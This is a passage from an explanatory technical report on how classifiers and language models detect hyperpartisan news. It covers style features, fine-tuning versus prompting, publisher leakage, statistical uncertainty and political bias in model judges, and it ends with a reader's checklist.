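The style features did best, but flagging every article would have given an F1 of 0.66, and ordinary vocabulary came within four points on both measures. What the program learned is also uncertain. All the mainstream articles came from large newsrooms with professional editors, so a program that recognised well-edited prose would have done well on this corpus. Such a program might pass a polished partisan magazine and flag a fair-minded local blog.

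The same features could not separate false stories from true ones. The best program, with the F1 of 0.46 mentioned earlier, had an accuracy of 0.55, lower than the 0.61 it would have reached by labelling every story true.

Style features take little computation, and people can inspect them. But writers can change their style, as Potthast and colleagues acknowledge. A publisher that wants to avoid flags could tone down its language while leaving out just as much information, and a style-based classifier would probably miss the bus-fare story if its insults were removed.

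### Why the two extremes look alike

Potthast and colleagues first used their program to sort articles into left-wing, right-wing and mainstream. It correctly identified only 20% of the left-wing articles and labelled two-thirds of the other left-wing articles as right-wing. The researchers suspected that the two sides wrote in much the same way, and they designed two more experiments to test this.

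In one experiment, a program trained only on right-wing and mainstream articles had to sort left-wing articles into those two groups. It put 74% of them with the right-wing articles. When the roles were reversed, the program put 66% of right-wing articles with the left-wing ones. A program trained on both sides recognised about 90% of each side's articles as hyperpartisan, so the two styles overlap a good deal but not completely. The paper doesn't report how many mainstream articles the one-sided programs misplaced, which readers would need to know to interpret the 74% and 66%. The program trained on both sides wrongly flagged 38% of mainstream articles.

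The other experiment used Unmasking, a method that Koppel and colleagues published in 2007 for deciding whether two texts have the same author. Two novels by one writer may be easy to tell apart because one has a heroine and uses "she" far more often. Without "she" and a few other such words, the novels look much alike. Novels by different writers differ in hundreds of small habits, so removing a few words makes little difference. Unmasking turns this into a procedure:

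1. Train a simple classifier to separate two sets of texts, and record its accuracy.
2. Remove the features that helped it most.
3. Train it again on the remaining features, and record the new accuracy.
4. Repeat many times and plot the results. The faster accuracy falls, the more alike the two sets are.

Potthast and colleagues applied this to whole groups of articles instead of single authors. They compared left with right, and each with the mainstream, using 100 articles from each group and averaging five runs. Accuracy fell distinctly faster for left against right than for either side against the mainstream.

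All three experiments suggest that the two sides write in a similar style, which is a good reason to train one classifier on articles from both. But all three used the same six hyperpartisan outlets, and the researchers compared the Unmasking curves by eye, without a statistical test. The styles may be similar partly because all six outlets were writing for Facebook users in the same week.

The researchers also used Unmasking to compare false news, real news and satire. False and real news were the most alike, which fits the classifier's failure to separate them. Satire differed from both, but the satirical articles came from another research group's corpus, and differences in how the two groups collected articles may explain some of this.

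### Fine-tuning a language model

A fine-tuned classifier starts with a model that has already learned a great deal about language from a very large collection of text. RoBERTa, for example, learned by guessing hidden words from the words around them. Fine-tuning then works as follows:

1. The builders add a small final layer that turns the model's representation of an article into one score for "hyperpartisan" and one for "not hyperpartisan".
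2. The model processes a labelled article, and the training program measures how far the scores are from the label.
3. The program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next articles.
4. It goes through the whole training set a few times and then stops, because a model that sees the same few hundred articles too often starts to memorise them.

Adjusting every number in a large model takes a lot of memory. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* used LoRA, which needs less memory because it freezes the original numbers and trains a small correction to some of them. LoRA represents the correction to a table of numbers as the product of two thinner tables. For a table of 1,024 by 1,024, which has 1,048,576 entries, the thinner tables here are 1,024 by 8 and 8 by 1,024. Together they have 16,384 entries, or 1.6%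 as many. Each experiment ran on a single graphics processor.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on the 645 SemEval training articles, going through them three times, and tested it on the 628 test articles. They repeated this five times and averaged the results:

| Model | Size (parameters) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 0.865 |
| RoBERTa-large | 354 million | 0.865 |
| POLITICS (RoBERTa with extra training on political news) | 125 million | 0.854 |
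| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 billion | 0.820 |
| Mistral Nemo Instruct | 12 billion | 0.733 |
| Qwen 2.5 Instruct | 7 billion | 0.677 |

(F1 here averages the scores for both categories, so it is close to accuracy on this evenly split test. The comparable average for the style classifier is 0.75, on a different corpus.)

RoBERTa classified about 543 of the 628 articles correctly, about 28 more than the best of the larger models. The larger models are decoders, which predict the next word using only the words before it. RoBERTa is an encoder, which uses the words on both sides of each word. The researchers suggest this helps encoders pick up nuances of wording.

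A simpler possibility is that three passes over 645 articles were too little training for the larger models. The paper lists one set of training settings for all of them. On the headline corpus, which has about 2,000 training examples, Qwen reached 0.812 and Mistral 0.833, close to RoBERTa-large's 0.850. Classifying headlines is a different task, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the decoders' low scores on articles may be due more to the training than to the models.

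Extra training on political text didn't help either. POLITICS scored slightly lower than plain RoBERTa, although the Harvey Mudd team had improved its results in 2019 by adapting BERT in a similar way.

A more practical weakness is that RoBERTa can take in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while the test articles average 757 when counted with Llama's tokenizer. Unless the builders split long articles into parts, the classifier ignores everything after the limit and would miss a tirade at the end of an otherwise sober report. The 2019 winner avoided this problem by condensing each sentence first.

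### Prompting with definitions, codebooks and examples

Prompting needs no training, so a team can start with an instruction and a list of articles. The same study tried several kinds of prompt on the three larger models:

- A bare instruction told the model that it was an expert on hyperpartisan news and asked it to choose between "hyperpartisan" and "neutral".
- A definition added that hyperpartisan articles contain personal attacks, loaded language and signs of ideology, and sometimes select facts to suit their case.
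- A codebook, written with a political scientist, gave the definition from the 2025 review and a table of contrasting signs. Hyperpartisan articles, for instance, say that a policy "will destroy" something, and neutral ones say that it "may".
- Examples showed the model between one and ten labelled articles before the new one.
- Step-by-step instructions had the model consider tone, rhetoric, framing, ideology, missing viewpoints and purpose, and give its verdict last.

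| F1 on the SemEval test articles | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare instruction | 0.678 | 0.686 | 0.780 |
| Definition | 0.738 | 0.740 | 0.789 |
| Codebook | 0.748 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| One random example | 0.751 | 0.716 | 0.718 |
| Ten random examples | 0.587 | 0.771 | 0.783 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.711 |
| Fine-tuned, for comparison | 0.820 | 0.733 | 0.677 |

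Only the short definition and the codebook improved on the bare instruction for all three models. The codebook produced the best prompted score, 0.810 with Qwen, but Mistral did better with the short definition. Step-by-step reasoning gave Llama its best prompted result but made Qwen do worse than it had with the bare instruction.

Adding examples to the prompt had equally inconsistent effects. On articles, Llama's score fell from 0.751 with one example to 0.587 with ten, while both other models improved. Ten articles of average length add more than 7,000 tokens to a prompt, and Llama may have stopped following the instructions, since its score on short headlines rose from 0.758 to 0.798 over the same range. But Mistral improved on articles and got worse on headlines, so length can't be the whole explanation. Choosing ten examples that differed from each other as much as possible raised Llama's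 score on articles to 0.696 and lowered Mistral's to 0.687.

Anyone who prompts a model therefore has to test the exact combination of model and prompt they plan to use, and test it again after changing either. Prompting doesn't require a training set, but these tests still require labelled articles.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning is generally the better method, and counts it as the winner in 28 of 33 comparisons for the larger models across all its tasks. On the SemEval articles, however, only Llama of these models did better with fine-tuning. Qwen did much better with the codebook, and Mistral reached 0.784 with seven examples, against 0.733 after fine-tuning. RoBERTa beat prompting on this corpus by 0.055, or about 34 of the 628 articles.

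The codebook also has the weakness of the definition it comes from, because most of its signs concern strong language. The step-by-step prompt at least has the model check whether the article ignores opposing arguments. All these prompts limit the model's answer to one of two words, so a platform has no threshold to raise when too many flags turn out to be wrong. Asking for a number from 0 to 100 would solve that problem.

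### Results from larger models

The Llama, Mistral and Qwen models the researchers tested were small even at the time. The team left out commercial models because of cost and reproducibility concerns, and its hardware could not run larger open models. The results are therefore poor evidence of what prompting can do today.

Tests of stronger models look discouraging at first. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 12,000 articles from the AllSides corpus, labelled left, centre and right in equal numbers. Each model saw the headline, the text and a few fixed examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 48% accuracy, and GPT-5 reached 47.5%, compared with 33% for guessing. The commercial models in particular labelled far too many articles "centre".

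The errors may come from the labels as much as from the models. According to *The explanation makes sense* (2026), about 97% of the article labels in what appears to be the same corpus match the outlet's rating. The Dutch newspapers and the PJ Media articles discussed earlier suggest that this is more likely because the labels partly record who published an article than because nearly every article leans the way its outlet does. If so, a model that correctly classifies a plain report from a left-leaning newspaper as "centre" would be marked wrong. Kennedy and colleagues themselves treat the labels as a practical reference, not as the truth.

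Models do much better when tested against labels from people who judged the content itself. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared several models on news articles that people had labelled for political bias. GPT, prompted without examples, agreed with the human labels more than any other model did, including RoBERTa. But Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2024) found that encoders such as RoBERTa generally beat the older GPT-3.5 at detecting hyperpartisan content in Persian.

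These findings don't show whether a current frontier model with a good codebook would beat a fine-tuned RoBERTa at detecting hyperpartisan articles. Left-right tests can't be used to settle this, and both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 already have stronger successors. A platform that has labelled 500 of its own articles could find out by testing both kinds of classifier on them. Prompting is the obvious place to start if the platform has no labelled articles for training, but a model with 125 million parameters will be far cheaper to run on millions of articles a day.

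### Language models as raters of partisanship

*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, the study mentioned earlier, provides the best evidence that prompted models can judge political content. It used GPT-4o to score transcripts of about 800 words from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Three trained research assistants rated 250 of the same transcripts on an 11-point scale, which the study converted to the same range.

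The five models in the study explained 75 to 84% of the variation in the average human scores (R²), with GPT-4o at 83%. GPT-4o agreed with individual raters about as well as they agreed with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.87 compared with 0.88. It did equally well on programmes that aired after its training data ended, so it was not just reproducing what others had written about them.

The television researchers reduced GPT-4o's scores to liberal, neutral and conservative and compared them with labels that people had given segments in an earlier study. The average F1 for the three categories was 0.78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.46 on the same measure with the AllSides labels. The labels probably explain much of the difference, because GPT-4o is older than the best models that Kennedy and colleagues tested.

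An R² of 0.83 probably overstates how well the method would work on an ordinary day's news. The researchers chose the 250 segments to cover the whole scale as evenly as possible, and R² compares a model's errors with the spread of the scores. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29, so an R² of 0.83 corresponds to a typical error of about 12 points. If most of a day's segments were near the middle, with a standard deviation of 18, the same 12-point error would give an R² of 0.56.

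The five models also used the scale differently. Compared with GPT-4o, Grok gave more extreme scores at both ends, Gemini and DeepSeek gave scores closer to the middle, and Llama's scores were slightly further left. The broad findings about television stations held despite these differences, but they would affect a platform that uses a fixed threshold. If it flags everything above 80, changing models could change whether it flags a segment, because one model might score the segment 82 and another 74.

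The main limitation of the scale for detecting hyperpartisan news is that it measures political side. The researchers found that inflammatory language moved a segment's score by only about one point on average, after accounting for whom the segment supported and attacked. This makes sense on a left-right scale because insults can come from either side, but a score far from 50 therefore doesn't necessarily indicate hyperpartisan content. To measure hyperpartisanship, a team would have to write a prompt about how a segment treats opponents and which arguments it leaves out, then check the scores against human ratings of both.

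Scoring all 3.5 million segments with GPT-4o would have been too expensive, so the researchers had it score 86,131 and trained a small neural network on about half of those scores. The network's scores matched the human ratings as well as GPT-4o's had, with an R² of 0.83. A platform could cut costs the same way, by having a strong model label several thousand articles and fine-tuning a small model on the results. The small model would also reproduce the strong model's mistakes, so people still need to label the test articles.

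### Classifying outlets instead of articles

Some bias doesn't show in any single article. A newspaper that never reports on corruption in the governing party can fill its pages with fair and accurate articles about other things. Rönnback, Emmery and Brighton (2025), in *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets*, built a classifier to detect such patterns.

Their data came from GDELT, a database that monitors news worldwide and automatically records each article's tone, length and themes. The researchers combined each website's English-language articles from 2022 into one row of figures. For each theme, the row shows the share of the site's articles that covered it, their average length, how positive or negative they were, and whether they had pictures. A site that rarely mentions global warming, or covers it only in very short items, therefore has different figures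 from one that covers it constantly.

The classifier learned to predict ratings of the sites' political leaning from these rows. One set of ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, and the other from earlier research that counted how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared links to each site on Twitter. The second method takes little effort and covers nearly 20,000 sites, but it measures a site's content only indirectly, through its audience.

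Rönnback and colleagues report that they can estimate the leaning of hundreds of thousands of sites with high accuracy. In one of their experiments, the classifier's inputs also included Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of each site's factuality and credibility. When the bias labels also come from Media Bias/Fact Check, that experiment partly tests whether the organisation's ratings are consistent with each other.

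In *Machine-learning media bias*, D'Alonzo and Tegmark (2022) trained a program to predict which of about a hundred newspapers had published an article, based on the phrases in the article, and then used the predictions to map the newspapers. Recognising the publisher, which is a fault in an article classifier, was the purpose here. The map has two dimensions, one for left and right and one for how closely a newspaper sides with the establishment. The second is relevant because communication scholars count hostility to the establishment as part of hyperpartisan news, and a left-right scale can't measure it.

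An outlet's score reflects how its articles tend to look, so it is only a starting estimate for any one article. The discussion of labels used two invented publishers, a site where 60 of every 100 articles are hyperpartisan and a newspaper where three are. If an article classifier catches 75% of hyperpartisan articles and wrongly flags 12.5% of the others, then in 100 articles from the partisan site it would flag 45 hyperpartisan articles and 5 ordinary ones, and 90% of its flags would be right. In 100 articles from the newspaper, it would flag about 2 hyperpartisan articles and 12 ordinary ones, and about 16% of its flags would be right.

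A platform that took the outlet into account would make fewer mistakes overall, but it would treat two identical articles differently because of who published them. If a partisan site began to publish careful reporting, the platform would keep flagging its articles until the site's rating was updated. Outlet scores seem better suited to deciding which outlets' articles people should check first than to judging an individual article.

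### Whether a model's reasons explain its verdict

A style-based classifier can list the features that contributed to a decision, whereas a fine-tuned RoBERTa gives only a score. A prompted model can write a paragraph about why it flagged an article. This looks like the explanation that the organisers of the 2019 contest called for, but it may not describe how the model reached its decision.

The television study prompted the model to give a score first, then an explanation of fewer than 30 words. A language model writes its answer in order, so the explanation could not have influenced the score. The explanation could accurately describe what influenced the score, or it could be only a plausible justification.

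The study does provide evidence that the explanations are informative about the scores. The researchers read many explanations and found eight recurring reasons, such as support for Republican views or blame directed at Democrats. They then had GPT-4o mark which of the eight were present in each segment. These marks alone accounted for 73% of the variation in scores on segments the researchers had set aside. A neural network that used the full transcripts accounted for 80%, so the eight reasons captured most of what the network could predict.

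GPT-4o produced both the marks and the scores, which could have made them agree artificially. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the human ratings, and the six reasons concerning support, criticism and blame were still associated with the scores in the same directions. This suggests that such reasons accompany partisan scores in general, but the analysis can't establish whether the reason given for a particular article led to its score, which a publisher appealing against a flag will want to know.

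The step-by-step prompt asks for the reasons before the verdict, so the reasons can affect the verdict, but they may not. With Qwen, this prompt reduced accuracy. The television researchers point out that human raters also reach judgments through mental processes that nobody can fully observe.

A more direct test is to change the article and run the model again. Suppose the model's explanation for flagging the bus-fare story is the phrase "shameless cash grab". The platform can delete that phrase. If the score hardly changes, the phrase was not decisive, but the other insults may have been enough to flag the story, so the platform should also test a version with all the insults removed. It can then restore the insults and change something that should not matter, such as the outlet's name or the council members' party. If the score changes and the explanation did not mention that detail, the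 explanation was incomplete.

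## Testing the classifier before trusting its score

A published score measures how one classifier did on one set of articles. How well that score predicts the classifier's performance on next month's news depends on how the researchers chose the articles. An evaluator should first check for leakage between the training and test data, because leakage makes the later checks meaningless.

### Outlets missing from the training data

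Outlets have recognisable habits, such as a subscription appeal at the end of a report or a standard way of opening one. If the same outlets appear in the training and test data, a classifier can score well by recognising the outlet and giving that outlet's usual label. This flaw is called publisher leakage, and a random split of the articles almost guarantees it.

In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) measured how much a classifier's score changes when its training data includes articles from the outlets it is tested on. They collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, with labels of left, centre or right from AllSides, and set aside 1,200 for testing, 100 from each of 12 outlets. They trained each model twice, once with other articles from those 12 outlets in the training data (the random split) and once without any (the split by outlet).

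| | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, split by outlet |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older neural network) | 66.2% | 32.3% |
| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% |
| Always giving the most common label | 41.7% | 41.7% |

Both columns use the same 1,200 test articles, so the articles themselves did not make the second test harder. The random split provided 17% more training articles, but that can hardly explain a drop of 43 points. BERT did worse on unfamiliar outlets than a program that gave every article the same label.

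The researchers also trained BERT to predict which of 73 outlets had published an article. It was correct 80% of the time, although they had removed authors' and outlets' names from the text.

The labels exaggerate the problem somewhat, because only 1,080 of the articles (3%) have a label that differs from their outlet's. A classifier that recognises the outlet can therefore get almost all the labels right.

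Baly and colleagues tried two ways of preventing BERT from using the outlet as a cue. In one, adversarial adaptation, a second classifier predicts the outlet from BERT's internal representation of the article, and the training procedure penalises BERT whenever the prediction is correct. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar outlets to 46.2%.

The other method, triplet loss, uses sets of three articles on the same topic: a reference article, one with the same slant from a different outlet, and one with a different slant from the same outlet. Training moves the reference article's representation towards that of the second article and away from that of the third. This raised accuracy to 51.4%, ten points better than always giving the most common label. The method may have more potential than this suggests, because every set needs an article that departs from its outlet's usual label, and at most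 1,080 articles did. With 35,017 sets, each of these must have appeared in more than 30 on average.

The paper's best result on unfamiliar outlets, 72.0%, came from a classifier that used both the article and the Twitter biographies of the outlet's followers. The biographies alone gave 62.7%. Most of that performance therefore comes from classifying the outlet, a method that gives every article from the same outlet the same label.

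Other studies have found smaller drops. In *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (2023), which used 389 news sites, a BERT classifier's score for predicting political leaning fell from 0.749 on a random split to 0.516 on unfamiliar sites. In *Yesterday's News* (2024), Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova trained a classifier to tell reliable from unreliable news on 4.2 million articles from 488 outlets, labelling each article by its outlet's rating. The classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect classification, was 0.48 on familiar outlets and 0.37 on unfamiliar ones. When they trained on only the most prolific outlet of each type, the gap grew from 0.1 to about 0.5. Training on many outlets therefore seems to be one of the best protections against leakage.

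Labelling texts individually also helps. Lyu and colleagues left each of their nine outlets out of training in turn and tested their headline classifier on the missing one, and its performance stayed consistent. People had labelled those headlines one by one, so recognising the outlet would have helped the classifier much less than if every headline had been given its outlet's label.

A split by outlet can still leak information if one company's sites appear in both the training and test sets. *Disentangling Structure and Style* (2023) reused Baly and colleagues' corpus but merged sister outlets, such as "CNN" and "CNN (Web News)", before splitting it.

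An evaluator who suspects leakage can give each outlet a random label, retrain the classifier and test it on a random split. The labels no longer mean anything, so a high score can only come from recognising outlets. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) reports this experiment for classifiers of reliable and unreliable news. RoBERTa's accuracy was between 95% and 97% with both the real and the random labels.

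### Cross-validation and the hidden test

The 2019 shared task avoided publisher leakage because its training and test articles came from different outlets. This holds only for scores on the 628 articles the organisers kept hidden, but researchers also report "SemEval-2019" results from the 645 public training articles or the much larger by-publisher corpus.

*Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* reports an accuracy of 92.62%, ten points above the winner of the shared task. Its classifier was trained on lists of numbers that Llama 4 Scout, a large language model, produced from the articles. The score comes from ten-fold cross-validation on the 645 public articles. This procedure splits the articles into ten parts, tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine, and averages the results.

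Cross-validation is a reasonable way to compare methods when data are scarce. The paper's best older network scored 83.72% under the same procedure, so the language model is probably a real improvement. But for several reasons, its 92.62% can't be compared directly with the winner's 82.2%.

Accuracy depends on the mix of labels, which differs between the public and hidden articles. A program that flagged nothing would be right about 63% of the public articles but only 50% of the hidden ones. On the hidden articles, the 2019 winner found 75.5% of the hyperpartisan ones and wrongly flagged 11.1% of the others, for an accuracy of 82.2%. With the same error rates on the public articles' mix, its accuracy would have been 83.9%.

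The paper doesn't mention keeping each outlet's articles in the same part, so the classifier probably also trained on other articles from the outlets it was tested on. Researchers who try many settings and report the best cross-validated score also benefit from luck, because they chose the settings using the same articles that produced the score. In 2019 the Harvey Mudd team's program scored about eight points lower on the hidden test articles than on the team's own.

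*Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* reports 0.865 for RoBERTa on the 628 test articles, which is a fairer comparison with the 2019 winner. The classifier with 92.62% might be better still, and running it once on those articles would help show whether it is, although its language model may have been trained on them.

The table with the 92.62% also contains an accuracy of 0.8218 for an LSTM. This is a cross-validated score for a different program from the 2019 winner, but readers can mistake it for the winner's 0.822 because the numbers are so close.

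### How much of the score is luck

A different set of 628 articles would have given the winner a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures this variation, is the square root of p × (1 − p) / n, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of articles. For the winner it is the square root of 0.822 × 0.178 / 628, or about 0.015. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 0.79 to 0.85. The next four teams' scores all fall within this interval.

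The false positive rate is less certain because it depends on only half of the articles. The winner wrongly flagged 35 of 314 ordinary articles, or 11.1%, and the interval runs from about 8% to 15%. That range matters to a publisher worried about wrong flags, because its upper end is nearly twice its lower end.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two programs are equally good. Because both programs classified the same articles, an evaluator can learn more from the articles that only one of them classified correctly. McNemar's test, a paired test, uses this idea.

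The winner classified 12 more articles correctly than the fifth-placed team. Suppose the two programs disagreed on 20 articles, with the winner right on 16 and the other right on 4. If the programs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Now suppose they disagreed on 120 articles, with the winner right on 66 and the other right on 54. The difference is still 12, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 30% of the time by chance. The accuracy scores are the same in both cases, so nobody can run the test from a published ranking unless researchers also release each program's decision on each article.

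These calculations assume that the articles are independent, but articles from one outlet tend to be similarly easy or hard to classify. The 1,200 test articles in the study by Baly and colleagues came from only 12 outlets. If they were independent, the best text-only score, 51.4%, would have an interval of about 3 points either way. If the correlation between correct answers within an outlet were 0.1 (an invented figure), the 1,200 articles would provide about as much information as 110 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 9 points either way.

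An evaluator can account for the choice of outlets with a bootstrap that resamples them. A program draws outlets at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the test set contains. It then recalculates accuracy on their articles and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results give an interval for the accuracy, though even this is rough with only 12 outlets.

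Training also involves chance, so the same model can score differently after two runs. Baly and colleagues trained each model only once, which makes their scores less certain than RoBERTa's average over five runs.

### New years, topics, countries and genres

A classifier that does well on unfamiliar outlets may still fail when the news changes. Verhoeven and colleagues tested several kinds of change on their corpus, which covers 2017 to 2022. For each, they compared performance on articles like those in the training data with performance on a kind of article they had left out.

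| What was missing from the training data | MCC on familiar articles | MCC on unfamiliar articles |
|---|---|---|
| Other years, same outlets | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Left-leaning outlets | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The pandemic brought many new words into the news, but the classifier performed no worse on it. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established outlets wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about earlier events. Leaving one political side out of the training data made the classifier perform much worse, which is a strong reason to train on both.

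Scores for individual years don't decline steadily over time. A classifier trained on 2020 data scored 0.47 on that year, 0.47 on 2021 and 0.45 on 2022, but only 0.34 on 2017. The researchers suspect that the 2017 data differ because they contain a different mix of outlets. The relative stability from 2020 to 2022 gives a platform only limited reassurance. The labels come from outlets and the same outlets appear in every year, so a classifier that partly recognised outlets would also hold up well.

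For hyperpartisan news itself, the evidence that accuracy falls over time is weak. When Lyu and colleagues tested a classifier of SemEval headlines on a year missing from its training data, its accuracy was 0.47 for 2016, 0.48 for 2017 and 0.66 for 2018. But the same kind of classifier scored only 0.51 on the ordinary split, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Classifiers of hyperpartisan news probably lose accuracy over time, because clues such as the word "trump" go out of date. A platform can measure any loss by running the unchanged classifier on a few hundred newly labelled articles every few months.

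Researchers know even less about how classifiers transfer between countries, because nearly all the English corpora cover American media. A classifier trained on attacks on Democrats and Republicans may score well on American articles but still miss a hyperpartisan article about a coalition dispute in the Netherlands, or mistake the ordinary rudeness of British parliamentary reporting for hyperpartisanship.

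Different kinds of articles also need separate tests. Verhoeven and colleagues counted satirical outlets as unreliable, but their classifier classified as unreliable only about 7% of articles from left-leaning satirical outlets and 14% from right-leaning ones. A platform that wants to exempt satire might welcome this, but could not have predicted it from the overall score. Opinion pieces matter more because there are so many of them. GPT-4o mini rated about 73% of articles in a sample of the corpus as at least partly subjective. A test set of mostly straight reports would reveal little about how many legitimate columns a classifier flags.

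### Error rates on the left and right

An average false positive rate can conceal a large difference between political sides. Suppose that the 314 ordinary articles in the 2019 test came equally from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, and that the winner's 35 wrong flags were distributed like this:

| | Ordinary articles | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 157 | 11 | 7% |
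| Right-leaning outlets | 157 | 24 | 15% |
| All | 314 | 35 | 11% |

These numbers are invented, since nobody has published the real distribution. If they were true, a right-leaning newspaper that published 1,000 ordinary articles a month would have about 150 of them wrongly flagged, and a left-leaning one would have about 70.

Even the whole test set would be barely large enough to measure this gap, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 7% and 15%, an evaluator would need about 240 ordinary articles from each side. Evaluators should also include centrist outlets as a separate group, because a classifier may wrongly flag both sides at the same rate but still flag them much more often than the centre.

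Verhoeven and colleagues found a disparity of this kind in their reliability classifier. They estimated its accuracy for different types of outlet after adjusting for other characteristics, such as how many of an outlet's articles were in the training data:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles from reliable outlets, wrongly classified as unreliable | 14% | 7% | 21% |
| Articles from questionable outlets, correctly classified as unreliable | 46% | 46% | 31% |

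The classifier wrongly flagged more articles from reliable right-leaning outlets, but it also missed more from unreliable right-leaning ones. It was therefore worse at telling reliable from unreliable outlets on the right, not simply stricter with them, even though the training data contained far more unreliable outlets from the right than from the left. Raising the threshold for right-leaning articles would reduce the wrong flags, but the classifier would then miss even more articles from unreliable outlets.

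Counting flags is not enough to detect such a disparity. If one side really publishes more hyperpartisan articles, an accurate classifier will flag that side more often. The useful comparison is between articles that people have read and labelled as not hyperpartisan, and even that comparison inherits any bias in their labels. (Whether a difference in error rates is unfair is a separate question, which arises when legitimate outlets complain.)

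### Political bias in language models used as judges

A platform that prompts a language model has no training set of its own to check for imbalance, but the model may have learned political associations from its training text. Most of the evidence for this concerns ratings of outlets' credibility, which is related to hyperpartisanship but not the same.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the web addresses of 7,523 news sites, but no articles, and asked for credibility ratings from 0 to 1. The models' ratings agreed closely with each other (average rank correlation 0.79) but only moderately with human experts' ratings (0.50). Agreement between several models is therefore poor evidence that they are right. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models may agree because they share training data.

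One study measured political bias by subtracting experts' ratings from each model's ratings of 2,683 sites with a known political leaning. In their default settings, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites by a statistically significant amount. The paper's abstract says all nine did, but the detailed results make exceptions of GPT-4 and o1-mini. A single line in the prompt could change the political balance of the results. Telling a model that it was a Republican made it favour right-leaning sites, and telling it that it was an independent removed the significant bias in five of the nine.

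Some errors were not political. Five of the nine models confused the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website with the Animal Legal Defense Fund's, which has the same address except for the ending.

The bias also appears when models have text to assess. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three models the homepages of 2,302 outlets. The models identified 85 to 97% of the outlets that the rating company NewsGuard considered unreliable. But all three wrongly classified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable substantially more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones, so a platform using them would make more false accusations against the right.

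*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three models' credibility ratings of 27 American and 20 German outlets with ratings from experts and the public. For the American outlets, the models' ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.80 to 0.84, with Democrats' at 0.36 to 0.44 and with Republicans' at −0.24 to −0.01. The experts' own ratings correlated with Democrats' at 0.72 and with Republicans' at −0.47. The models may therefore seem to lean left partly because they reproduce expert opinion, and whether that counts as bias depends on whether the experts are right.

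This can't fully explain the earlier findings, because Yang and Menczer measured how far the models departed from the experts. The close match with experts in 2026 may also be partly due to the models having memorized the ratings. Two of the three models sometimes mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check, the source of the expert ratings, when they explained their answers.

The main concern with articles is that a model may react to who is speaking or which party is under attack instead of how the article treats its opponents. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' agreement about identical texts broke down once the prompt named a source. The sources were other language models and people of particular nationalities, so the size of the effect for newspapers is unknown. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) cites an experiment in which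 the tone assigned to identical phrases changed with the political target. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) reports that its model associated climate change with Democrats and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued.

The best evidence to the contrary is *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, whose main findings held when four models with different political leanings repeated GPT-4o's scoring. But the models could agree broadly and still have a small bias in borderline cases, where a slight change in score can change the label.

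A platform can measure how much an outlet's name affects the model's verdicts by running 200 ordinary articles twice, once with a left-leaning outlet's name attached and once with a right-leaning one's. If the model flags 18 articles under the left-leaning name and 32 under the right-leaning one, the names must have changed at least 14 verdicts, because the texts are identical. The platform can also swap party names, provided the stories remain plausible. An invented dispute about bus fares is plausible with either party in charge, but swapping the parties in a report on abortion law may contradict what the model has learned about them.

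Testers also need to run the model several times on the unchanged articles to measure how much its verdicts vary without any edits. In the study by Wenzel Neves and colleagues, one model given the same prompt ten times returned its most common answer only 87% of the time, even at the setting meant to make its answers repeatable.

Hiding the outlet's name is a sensible precaution but may not be enough. Verhoeven and colleagues tested two models that write out their reasoning before answering, and both outperformed the fine-tuned classifier on a sample of 28,000 articles. The models' reasoning often referred to the reputations of the publishers and people quoted in the text. Such knowledge can be useful, but relying on it resembles publisher leakage and prevents a new or little-known outlet from being judged on its writing alone.

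### A checklist for reading a published score

1. Which articles produced the score? For "SemEval-2019", find out whether it was the 628 hidden articles, cross-validation on the 645 public ones, or the by-publisher corpus.
2. Did any outlet or its sister sites appear in both the training and test data?
3. What would a program score if it gave every article the same label?
4. How many articles and outlets were in the test, and how wide is the confidence interval?
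5. If the paper claims to beat another classifier, did both classify the same articles, and did the researchers use a paired test?
6. Do the test articles resemble the ones to be screened in date, country, topic and genre?
7. What are the false positive rates for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets?
8. If a language model gave the verdicts, could it have seen the test labels in training, and do its verdicts change when the outlet or party changes?

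## Setting the threshold: how many flags will be wrong

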